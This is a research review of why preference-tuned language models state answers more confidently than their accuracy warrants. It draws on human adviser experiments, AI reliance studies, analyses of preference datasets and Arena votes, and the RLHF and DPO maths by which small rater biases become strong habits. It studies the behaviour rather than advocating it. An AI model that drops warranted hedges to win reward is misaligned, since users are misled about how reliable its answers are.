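Language models' confident answers have been right less often than their wording suggests. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with instructions to explain their reasoning or say how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Preferring the confident answers would have helped a reader, but taking "I'm certain" literally would have been badly misleading.

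### Do people punish confident mistakes?

Tenney and colleagues proposed that listeners presume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence that it doesn't. In studies from 2007 and 2008, summarised by Sah and colleagues, they gave people invented eyewitness testimony. An exposed error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less damage to an unsure witness's.

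Sah and colleagues tested this with prizes for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser gave each participant a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Confident advisers put that likelihood at 95% on average, and unsure advisers put it at 30%. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time.

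Participants later rated their adviser's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Confidence raised the scores of advisers who turned out to be right (4.00, against 3.67 for unsure advisers) and lowered the scores of those who turned out to be wrong (2.23, against 2.84 for unsure advisers).

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. One group learned this for free, and another never learned it. A third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph; a perfect estimate earned two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved their estimates towards the adviser's, where 0 means no change and 1 means they adopted the advice completely.

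| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Participants who received no information moved about as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice. They also rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20), whether or not those advisers were right.

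Raters are probably most like the group that could buy information, because they can often look up a fact but it takes time. Only 44% of that group ever paid. Participants bought information an average of 1.58 times out of five with an unsure adviser and 0.63 times with a confident one. If raters behave the same way, they will find fewer errors in confident answers than in unsure ones, even when both contain equally many. This could help explain why the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment reported so few errors in assertive answers. Raters would also seldom punish confident mistakes, because they would seldom discover them.

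Confidence affected people's ratings of the adviser less than it affected their beliefs. In the group that could buy information, it changed how far people followed the advice but had no clear effect on the adviser's credibility score. In the group with no information, it raised the score by only about a third of a point. Preference tuning uses ratings, so the smaller effects may be more relevant. However, each participant dealt with only one adviser. Raters usually compare two answers side by side, as Price and Stone's students compared two advisers, which makes a difference in tone easier to notice.

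### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

A forecaster who says "There is a 70% chance of rain" with complete assurance sounds competent, even though the forecast is uncertain. One who says "I'm not sure, but maybe it will rain" gives less information and also sounds ignorant.

In 2018, Gaertig and Simmons reported that people rated advisers less favourably when they said they were not sure, but not when they gave a range or a probability. They argued that people do not dislike uncertain advice itself. If this holds for raters, they would mark down "I'm not sure" more than a precise probability. A bias against hedges would then be partly a bias against speakers who seem not to know their subject. Raters could make this distinction without learning the right answer, because it depends only on the wording.

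High confidence can also count against a speaker. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. A listener who stops to ask whether anyone could be so sure may take extreme confidence as a sign of poor judgement. Reflective thinking made no difference when the situation itself was highly certain. It would therefore probably give listeners little protection against being swayed by confidence on questions with settled answers, such as the capital of a country, where a competent speaker could well be certain.

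Choosing raters because they are generally thoughtful could make the bias toward confident speakers worse. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more inclined to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying effortful thought is different from questioning one's first impression, so the two results may be compatible.

### When the speaker is an AI

Thomas and McFadyen's model assumes that speakers are as confident as their evidence warrants, but people don't always behave that way when they can gain from misleading each other. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) repeated the shapes task, but the better-informed player earned most if the partner chose the wrong shape. On 31% of trials, that player initially held back the right answer, which hid the usual signal of strong evidence.

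A chatbot receives no such payment, but if its training rewards a confident tone whatever the evidence, the tone becomes unreliable in a similar way. Even so, the experiments give little sign that people discount a chatbot's confidence as they would a car dealer's.

People may see more confidence in an AI than in a person. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices and judged how confident each agent seemed. They attributed more confidence to the AI even when its behaviour was identical to the human's. The difference was smaller when the agents categorised emotions than when they did visual or general knowledge tasks. A further manipulation indicated that the difference came from participants' existing beliefs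 about the agents' abilities.

These participants judged how confident the agents were, not whether to believe them. Still, the result suggests that a plain statement could sound more confident from a chatbot than from a person, and that a chatbot may need a stronger hedge to convey the same doubt.

Zhou and colleagues tested how a chatbot's wording affects whether people rely on it. They asked 25 people in the United States to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each player saw 106 questions about capital cities that few people know. For each question, players saw the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

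Players relied on answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", 89.4% of the time, plain statements 86.3% and hedged answers 9.5%. Strengtheners therefore added only about three percentage points over plain statements, so a chatbot would only need to stop hedging to sound sure to these players.

The results for individual phrases show that people distinguish between degrees of doubt:

| Opening of the reply | Players who relied on it |
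|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

The low average for hedges comes mostly from phrases that express strong doubt, many of which end in "maybe it's". "I think" roughly halved reliance compared with a plain statement. With 25 players, one person's choice changes a percentage by four points, so small differences mean little. For example, "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20%, while the same phrase with "I am" scored 8% or less.

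The players could look up an answer without penalty, so even slight doubt was a good reason to do it. Their choices don't show that they disliked the hedged replies, which may have been what they wanted from an assistant that didn't know the answer. A rater who must pick the better of two answers can't show approval of a hedged reply by choosing to look up the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also ran three versions with feedback, each with 25 new players and 50 rounds. Players now saw Marvin's full answers and learned the result each time. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer. When right answers always came with strengtheners and wrong ones with hedges, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

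In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but included strengtheners. Players relied on such answers 73% of the time, and 76% of their decisions in those rounds were correct. Marvin's wording matched its accuracy in the remaining 30 rounds, but the players' score rose only to 86%. In the underconfident version, where five correct answers were hedged, their score rose from 66% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people recover more easily from an underconfident model than from an overconfident one. The groups were small. The researchers had also removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, so ordinary users might score lower.

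The players in the overconfident version made sensible choices, although the researchers describe them as relying too much on Marvin. Two thirds of the answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds were right, so players who relied on all of them would still have gained points. Players could learn from feedback how often confident answers were wrong, but not which ones.

The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a study of AI search answers by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which the first-person "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's distinction, since the first phrase casts doubt on the speaker and the second on the subject. The hedges that best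 protect users from errors may also be the ones that lower a chatbot's ratings most, though an experiment on reliance can't establish that.

Showing doubt doesn't always make people check more. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no indication of uncertainty, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led people to do fewer internet searches and follow fewer links, perhaps because such a detailed display made the answer look already checked. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people were more likely to check an unsure adviser.

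Of these AI studies, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rating task, because it asked people how useful they found an AI. The 184 participants solved logic puzzles with advice that came with confidence scores. Low and poorly calibrated scores led them to reject even accurate advice. They found the AI more useful when its confidence was high, but also when it was well calibrated. An AI that raised all its scores could therefore gain approval for sounding sure and lose some for being miscalibrated. Raters can respond to miscalibration only if they notice it, which is probably easier with a logic puzzle they can work through than with a factual claim they would have to look up.

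## Do preference datasets reward certainty or punish doubt?

In an experiment, researchers can change the wording of an answer and see how people react. Developers, however, train assistants on stored preference pairs, in which tone varies along with length, accuracy and much else. If tone influenced raters' choices in these pairs, the chosen answers should express more certainty than the rejected ones, or less doubt.

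A reward for certainty would push a model from "It's Nouakchott" towards "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", while a penalty on doubt would only push it from "I think it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott". The penalty alone could still make the model sound sure, since people tend to take plain statements as confident.

### From finished models back to base models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of confident phrasing by working back from finished models to a reward model and then to the preference data.

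The researchers compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. They also compared the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat versions, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers searched the replies for 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners than hedges.

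The researchers conclude that the preference for strengtheners began with RLHF, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 model still hedged more. This conclusion rests on one GPT-3 model at each stage, since the Llama 2 comparison can't separate fine-tuning from RLHF. OpenAI also trained the three GPT-3 models for its own purposes, so they may differ in other ways that affect tone.

Preference tuning doesn't always have this result. Of the nine deployed models in the study, six used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more.

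The prompts also limit what we can conclude from the reversal. Of the 49 prompts, 40 asked the model to express its certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt was just the question, only about 5% of answers contained a phrase expressing either, so the models rarely used strengtheners unprompted. RLHF seems to have changed which kind of phrase they used when the prompt asked for one.

Zhou and colleagues also made the models' word choice more random. RLHF concentrates a model's probability on wordings that earn high rewards, so more random sampling might have brought the hedges back. Even at the maximum setting, the models used strengtheners more often than hedges.

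### A reward model that prefers plain statements

Zhou and colleagues next tested a reward model directly, one from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" The whole response was just an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", drawn from 30 that models often produce.

The reward model gave plain openings an average reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges -1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps of this size would make a plain opening beat a hedge more than 99% of the time and a strengthener about 96% of the time. A strengthener would beat a hedge about 94% of the time. The reward model therefore scored emphatic certainty well below plain statements, and hedging lower still.

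These scores fit the behaviour of the finished models. A model trained on this reward model would score best by stating its answers plainly. If a prompt required some expression of confidence, a strengthener would lower its score less than a hedge would. However, OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models, so the match is suggestive at most.

A more serious problem is that the responses never named a city. This reward model was trained on human comparisons of mostly complete texts, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" with nothing after it looks like a failure to answer. Its low score could reflect a dislike of doubt, a dislike of non-answers, or confusion at an unusual input. A better test would put the same correct answer after each opening, and later reward-model tests do use complete answers.

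### Hedges and strengtheners in the data

Zhou and colleagues then searched four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. The datasets contain comparisons of web-based answers, summaries, replies to instructions, and conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the last column of the table follows from the other two.

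| Phrase in the text | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with the phrase was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |

Chosen texts contained slightly fewer strengtheners than rejected ones, though the researchers had expected more. They also contained fewer hedges. Both differences were statistically significant.

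In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favor of certainty.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since strengtheners didn't beat plain text on any of these measures. The second half is less clear, because texts with strengtheners also lost to plain texts, by the same 9% as hedged texts did. In the overall counts, raters chose hedged texts only about one percentage point less often than texts with strengtheners. The best evidence of a special penalty on doubt is the direct comparison, in which hedged texts lost to texts with strengtheners. Raters seem to have slightly preferred texts with neither hedges nor strengtheners, and to have preferred strengtheners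 when choosing between the two.

All of these differences are small. If "9% more often" means raters chose the plain text in 54.5% of comparisons and the hedged one in 45.5%, the reward gap that best fits those choices would be about 0.18 points. In the reward-model test, the gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.9 points, more than 30 times as large. Training can exaggerate a weak pattern, but a mismatch this large suggests the test also measured something else, such as the missing answers.

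The small counts don't rule out a stronger bias in particular settings. Only about one text in twenty contained a hedge, so most pairs could not show how raters felt about hedging. The role of a hedge also varies between datasets. Adding "possibly" to a summary may misreport something the article stated as fact, while "I'm not sure" may be a polite way to avoid helping with a dangerous request. The researchers developed their search patterns on answers to multiple-choice questions and warn that other kinds of text may need different ones.

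One of the four datasets is "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". As its name suggests, it is not a straightforward record of human judgement, so the pooled figures may partly reflect how its makers built the pairs.

### Confidence in Chatbot Arena votes

Counting phrases misses answers that sound sure or doubtful without them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a language model to judge tone instead. Their main dataset was a sample of 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better response. The votes date from June to August 2024.

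For each pair, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which response showed more of each of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements". It could also decide that a trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared these judgements with the human votes and summarised the match as a single number, which they call strength:

$$\text{strength}=(2a-1)\times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response as showing more of the trait. Within those pairs, $a$ is the share in which people voted for the response the judge picked. The value of $2a-1$ is 1 if people always voted for that response, 0 if they did so half the time, and -1 if they never did. A trait can therefore have low strength because people care little about it or because responses seldom differ on it.

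The table separates the two parts. The researchers report strength, relevance and the value of $2a-1$, from which the last column follows.

| Trait shown more by one response | Strength | Pairs in which it applied | Votes for that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | +0.17 | 71% | 62% |
| Verbosity | +0.16 | 96% | 58% |
| Factual correctness | +0.11 | 30% | 67.5% |
| Confident statements | +0.10 | 43% | 61.5% |
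| Admitting limitations or uncertainty | -0.05 | 27% | 41% |
| Refusing to answer | -0.05 | 7% | 12.5% |

Confidence and factual correctness have almost the same strength, but for different reasons. Voters favoured correctness more strongly, while responses differed in confidence more often. The similar values, +0.10 and +0.11, therefore don't show that voters cared about the two equally.

The Arena figures can't show whether voters reward certainty or punish doubt, because the judge only decided which of two responses was more confident. A plain answer is more confident than a hedged one and less confident than an emphatic one, so the more confident response would still win more often if voters disliked hedges and were indifferent to strengtheners. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, even though the positive strength for confidence is twice the size of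 the negative strength for doubt.

Findeis and colleagues applied the same method to two other datasets. PRISM contains conversations about controversial subjects and values, rated by a demographically diverse group. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each rated by several people. The table again shows how often raters chose the response that showed more of the trait.

| Dataset | Confident statements | Admitting limitations or uncertainty | Refusing to answer |
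|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 61.5% | 41% | 12.5% |
| PRISM | 61% | 48% | 33.5% |
| MultiPref | 64.5% | 53% | 59% |

Raters' preference for the more confident response barely changes from one dataset to the next, and by this measure confidence had the most consistent results of all 40 traits. Raters clearly penalize admitting limitations or uncertainty only in Chatbot Arena, and in MultiPref they slightly prefer it.

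Some of the apparent penalty on doubt may be a penalty on not getting an answer. The trait covers admissions of limitations, such as "I can't browse the internet", as well as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I think it was 1987". The three datasets rank in the same order on tolerance for these admissions as on tolerance for refusals, but three datasets are too few to establish a link.

Findeis and colleagues also used their method to compare two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the one that appeared on Chatbot Arena in 2025 and the one Meta released to the public. Here, strength measures how consistently one version shows more of a trait than the other. The Arena version was almost always more verbose (strength 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), but it admitted limitations or uncertainty only slightly less (-0.03). If Meta was trying to win votes with this version, it relied mainly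 on changes other than suppressing doubt.

### Experts and other raters

Raters who know a subject might pay less attention to tone. MultiPref allows a partial check of this, because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo rated every pair of responses.

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured similar traits, but the experts did so less strongly. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The pattern was similar for formatting and formal language. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and the model even more so, may follow simpler rules of thumb.

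This fits Wu and Aji's finding that experts were less impressed by long answers than the crowd was, but it doesn't establish the same for confident answers. Confidence is not among the five traits on which MultiPref's groups of raters differed most, so the groups were at most about 0.06 apart on it. Its strength among all the human raters was only 0.06, so the relative difference between the groups could be large or zero.

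GPT-4 Turbo's ratings matter because developers now often use models to label preference pairs. On the traits that differed most, its ratings showed the same preferences as human ratings, but more strongly.

### Can an AI judge recognise confidence?

The results from Findeis and colleagues depend on Gemini's judgement of which response is more confident. To check this judgement, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand without seeing Gemini's labels. When both thought confidence applied to a pair, they picked the same response 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For verbosity, they agreed 89% of the time. Gemini matched the researchers' combined judgement of confidence in 84% of the pairs where both that judgement and Gemini's treated confidence as applicable.

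On factual correctness, by contrast, the two people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but Gemini agreed with their combined judgement only 64% of the time in the set-up used for the main results. The response Gemini picked as more correct also tended to be the one it picked as more confident, better formatted and more verbose. The researchers say that such links may often be real but that Gemini's own biases may exaggerate them. A judge that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy would make voters appear to reward accuracy when they were responding to tone.

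AI judges can also give conflicting confidence ratings. When the researchers compared newer models with GPT-4o, Gemini rated GPT-5.1 Chat less confident than GPT-4o (-0.12), whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it much more confident (+0.44). Both rated GPT-5.1 Chat far less verbose. One possible explanation is that Claude treated short, unqualified answers as confident, while Gemini treated elaboration as a sign of confidence.

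The choice of judge may also affect the analysis of human preferences. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, confidence had a strength of 0.21 in the expert ratings of a sample of 1,000 MultiPref comparisons. With Gemini as the judge, it had a strength of 0.06 in all the human ratings of the full dataset. The judge may not account for the whole gap, because the samples and raters also differ, but a single figure for the effect of confidence is not very reliable.

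### What emerges without a list of traits

A list of traits can only reveal preferences for traits that someone thought to include. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used an algorithm to find the differences between responses. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. A language model named each feature from examples.

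Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, while holding the difference in length constant. Several of the features they found involve certainty or doubt:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | -14 points | 23% |
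| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | -8 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | -14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point | 12% |

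The HH-RLHF result is the strongest sign in these analyses of a penalty on doubt, and length can't explain it. It is not independent of the phrase counts by Zhou and colleagues, because they included the same dataset. The feature also combines uncertainty with deflection. "I'm not sure, but try restarting the router" and "Why do you want to know?" might both count, although only the first helps the user.

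Movva and colleagues warn that raters may want a helpful answer where one is possible, while a model trained on their choices learns to avoid all uncertainty. Citing Zhou and colleagues, they say this supports earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. This overstates the earlier work, because Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and tested a reward model but did not train an assistant on HH-RLHF.

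In the other datasets, the effect of certainty depends on the setting. Reddit users, whose preferences come from upvotes on comments written by people, favoured definitive answers. PRISM's raters marked down definitive opinions on contentious subjects, but marked down refusals to take any position even more. Yet Findeis and colleagues found that the more confident response usually won in PRISM. Both PRISM findings can be true if raters like confident factual statements but dislike firm opinions on abortion or religion. A developer who mixes Reddit and PRISM data would be combining opposite preferences about definitive answers.

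The features captured 93% of the predictive signal that a trained reward model could find in the Chatbot Arena pairs, but only 30% in the HH-RLHF pairs. Raters' choices in HH-RLHF therefore depended mostly on things these features don't describe.

The study also provides little evidence about factual questions. In the conference version, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain that they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might be the main influence on those choices and their numerical representation probably doesn't capture it. Their results therefore mainly concern advice and opinion, where a direct answer may simply be more useful. Hedging about a fact could have a different effect.

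### Why these correlations can't separate tone from accuracy

Raters who care only about accuracy will still favour confident answers if these are right more often. Zhou and colleagues found that confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, which gives an idea of how large this effect could be when a rater compares one of each.

If errors are independent, only the confident answer is right in 36% of pairs, and only the hedged answer is right in 15%. If raters pick the correct answer in those pairs and choose at random in the remaining 49%, the confident answer wins about 60.5% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the more confident response won 61.5% of the time. The closeness of the two figures is a coincidence, since the questions and models were different, but the calculation shows that raters who don't favor confidence could still produce a preference of that size.

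Raters who can't judge accuracy and simply follow tone could still seem to reward accuracy. If confident answers are right more often, these raters would pick many right answers.

Researchers can separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy by comparing only equally accurate answers or by including accuracy in the regression. Both methods require a good measure of accuracy. If the measure is noisy, some of the effect of accuracy will still look like an effect of tone. If the measure comes from an AI judge that is biased toward confident answers, the regression may instead attribute part of the effect of tone to accuracy.

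Other differences between responses cause the same problem. The two responses in an Arena pair usually come from different models, and the better model's answer may be more accurate, better organised and more assertive. Movva and colleagues adjusted for length, but the strength measure does not adjust for it.

Whether a confident tone causes raters' choices may not matter at first in training because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause those choices. If confident answers win because they are usually right, a reward model that can't check facts may still learn to reward the tone. The assistant could then raise its reward by dropping its hedges, without becoming more accurate.

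The remedy depends on this distinction. Teaching raters to tolerate hedging would help if they dislike doubt, but it would do little if they already judge answers on accuracy and the reward model is using tone as a proxy for accuracy.

### What a matched comparison would need

To isolate tone, researchers would have to show raters the same answer in different wordings, with the same facts, formatting and length. If a rater sees only two versions and prefers "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouakchott", the rater could like the strengthener or dislike the hedge. Adding a plain version, "It's Nouakchott", separates the two explanations. Raters who reward certainty would prefer the emphatic version to the plain one, and raters who punish doubt would prefer the plain version to the hedged one.

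A test for rater bias toward certainty would need wrong answers as well as right ones. A rater who knows that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania has good reason to prefer a plain answer to a hedged one, because the hedge adds needless doubt. If the answer given is Nouadhibou, another Mauritanian city, the same rater should prefer the hedged version because it is less misleading. Choosing the more certain wording in both cases would suggest either bias or not knowing the answer, so researchers would also have to record what each rater knew.

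Even this experiment would not fully separate raters' taste for confident wording from their beliefs about accuracy. Raters who have learned that hedged answers are often wrong may mark them down for that reason, even though hedging in the experiment carries no information about accuracy. Researchers could address this by telling raters beforehand that every version of the answer is wrong. If raters still prefer the more confident wording, they can't be choosing it because they think it is more likely to be right.

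The task should also resemble the one used to collect training data, where people see two answers side by side and choose the better one. Participants did not make such a choice in the wording experiments by Park and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues.

Finally, the experiment would have to be large. If raters choose the plain version over the hedged one 54.5% of the time, a study needs nearly 1,000 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual significance level. If the true figure is 52%, it needs about 5,000. Repeated choices by the same person are not independent, so a study with a few dozen raters could easily miss a bias of the size the preference data suggest.

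## How can a slight rating bias become a strong habit in a model?

Preference tuning can amplify even a preference that takes nearly 1,000 comparisons to detect, because it moves the model towards whatever earns the most reward rather than matching the raters' percentages. If confident wording earns slightly more reward than hedged wording at equal quality, the trained model may use it far more often than raters chose it. How much more often depends mainly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

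### From a small bonus to a large shift

Suppose the learned reward has two parts:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,c(y)$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the quality that the ratings are meant to measure, $c(y)$ is 1 if the answer sounds confident (which includes plain statements) and 0 if it hedges, and $b$ is the bonus for a confident tone. When two answers are equally good but only one sounds confident, their rewards differ by $b$. If raters choose the confident one with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives $b=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 0.20 when $p$ is 55%.

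RLHF and DPO both aim for the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift. That goal can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on the model in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled.

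Now compare a confident answer $y_c$ with an equally good hedged answer $y_h$. Both $Z(x)$ and the quality cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_h\mid x)}=e^{b/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b=0.20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that started out using the two wordings equally often would end up using the confident one 88% of the time. If raters chose the confident answer only 52% of the time, $b$ would be 0.08, the odds would rise 2.2-fold, and the model would use the confident wording 69% of the time.

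| Raters choose the confident answer | Bonus $b$ | Increase in odds, $\beta=0.1$ | Confident share, from 50% | Confident share, from 10% | Confident share, from 50%, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2-fold | 69% | 20% | 83% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 3.3-fold | 77% | 27% | 92% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4-fold | 88% | 45% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58-fold | 98% | 87% | 99.97% |

Because $b$ is the logarithm of the raters' odds, $e^{b/\beta}$ equals those odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, training turns odds of $55/45$ into $(55/45)^{10}$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule and put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and at $\beta=0.1$ the ideal model gives it 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same effect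 with synonyms, where a preference that hardly matters to anyone could make a model almost always use one word.

At $\beta=1$, a model that started at 50% would match the raters' 55%. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that with no penalty, an answer that people prefer "very slightly" gets all the probability.

The result also depends on the starting model. A model that hedges nine times out of ten would still hedge slightly more than half the time after training with a 55% bias. Wording that the starting model never produces stays at zero probability, because zero multiplied by 7.4 is still zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case "preference collapse".

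The same exponent applies to real differences in quality, which are often larger than the tone bonus. If raters prefer right answers to wrong ones 80% of the time at equal tone, a right answer has a quality advantage of 1.39 points, and a tone bonus of 0.20 can't make a confident wrong answer beat a hedged right one. The bonus decides the outcome where raters see little difference in quality, and it can also override a mild preference for an honest hedge. Suppose raters with no tone bias would prefer the hedged version of a doubtful answer 53% of the time. The hedged version then has an advantage of 0.12, which is smaller than the 0.20 bonus, so the model would give the confident version about 69% of the time.

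### Why more ratings don't remove the bias

Careless clicks favour confident and hedged answers about equally, so they tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a preference that raters share remains. Collecting more ratings only makes the measurement of that preference more precise.

A bias in a minority of raters can be enough. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points. This shifts the overall preference from 50% to 53% and the reward gap by 0.12. They are concerned with distressed raters who might favour emotionally validating answers, and they stress that the size of any such effect in real systems has not been measured. The arithmetic is the same for tone. If a fifth of ratings came from people who chose the confident answer 65% of the time and the rest were neutral, the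 ideal model at $\beta=0.1$ would go from giving the confident answer 50% of the time to giving it 77% of the time.

When raters have opposite biases, the biases cancel out. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that a model can absorb only the part of a bias that raters share, because it never sees who rated which answer. The paper also proves that preference pairs alone can't reveal how large the shared part is. If every rater leans towards confident answers, the data look the same as if confident answers were better by that amount. Someone therefore has to decide, on grounds other than the preference data, how much of the preference for confidence is legitimate.

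Raters also seem to prefer conventional text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they favour answers that base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct, and notes that this effect persists with more preference data.

### How closely does real training follow the formula?

The formula describes an ideal model that has fully optimised a reward containing exactly the raters' bias. A test by Ferrara and colleagues shows how far practice can fall short of this ideal. They signed pairs of chatbot answers with names and simulated 60 raters with known biases towards certain names. When two answers differed only in whether the name was a woman's or a man's, the raters chose the woman's name about 72% of the time. The starting model, with half a billion parameters, signed with women's and men's names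 equally often. After DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the probability that it signed with a woman's name was 96%.

That is a strong habit from a moderate preference, but the formula predicts more than 99.99%. The odds rose about 27-fold instead of 13,000-fold, so training achieved about a third of the predicted shift on a logarithmic scale. If the same fraction applied to a 55% preference for confident answers, the model would go from giving confident answers 50% of the time to about 67%, rather than the 88% the formula predicts. But a smaller shift may be easier to reach in full, so this is only a rough guide.

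Equally strong preferences in the data can also have unequal effects on a model. In the same study, real raters chose much longer answers roughly 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown formatting about as often. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens but raised its use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that 59% of the ratings compared answers of clearly different length, while only 26% compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the texts in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, so a bias against them might have even fewer chances to influence training.

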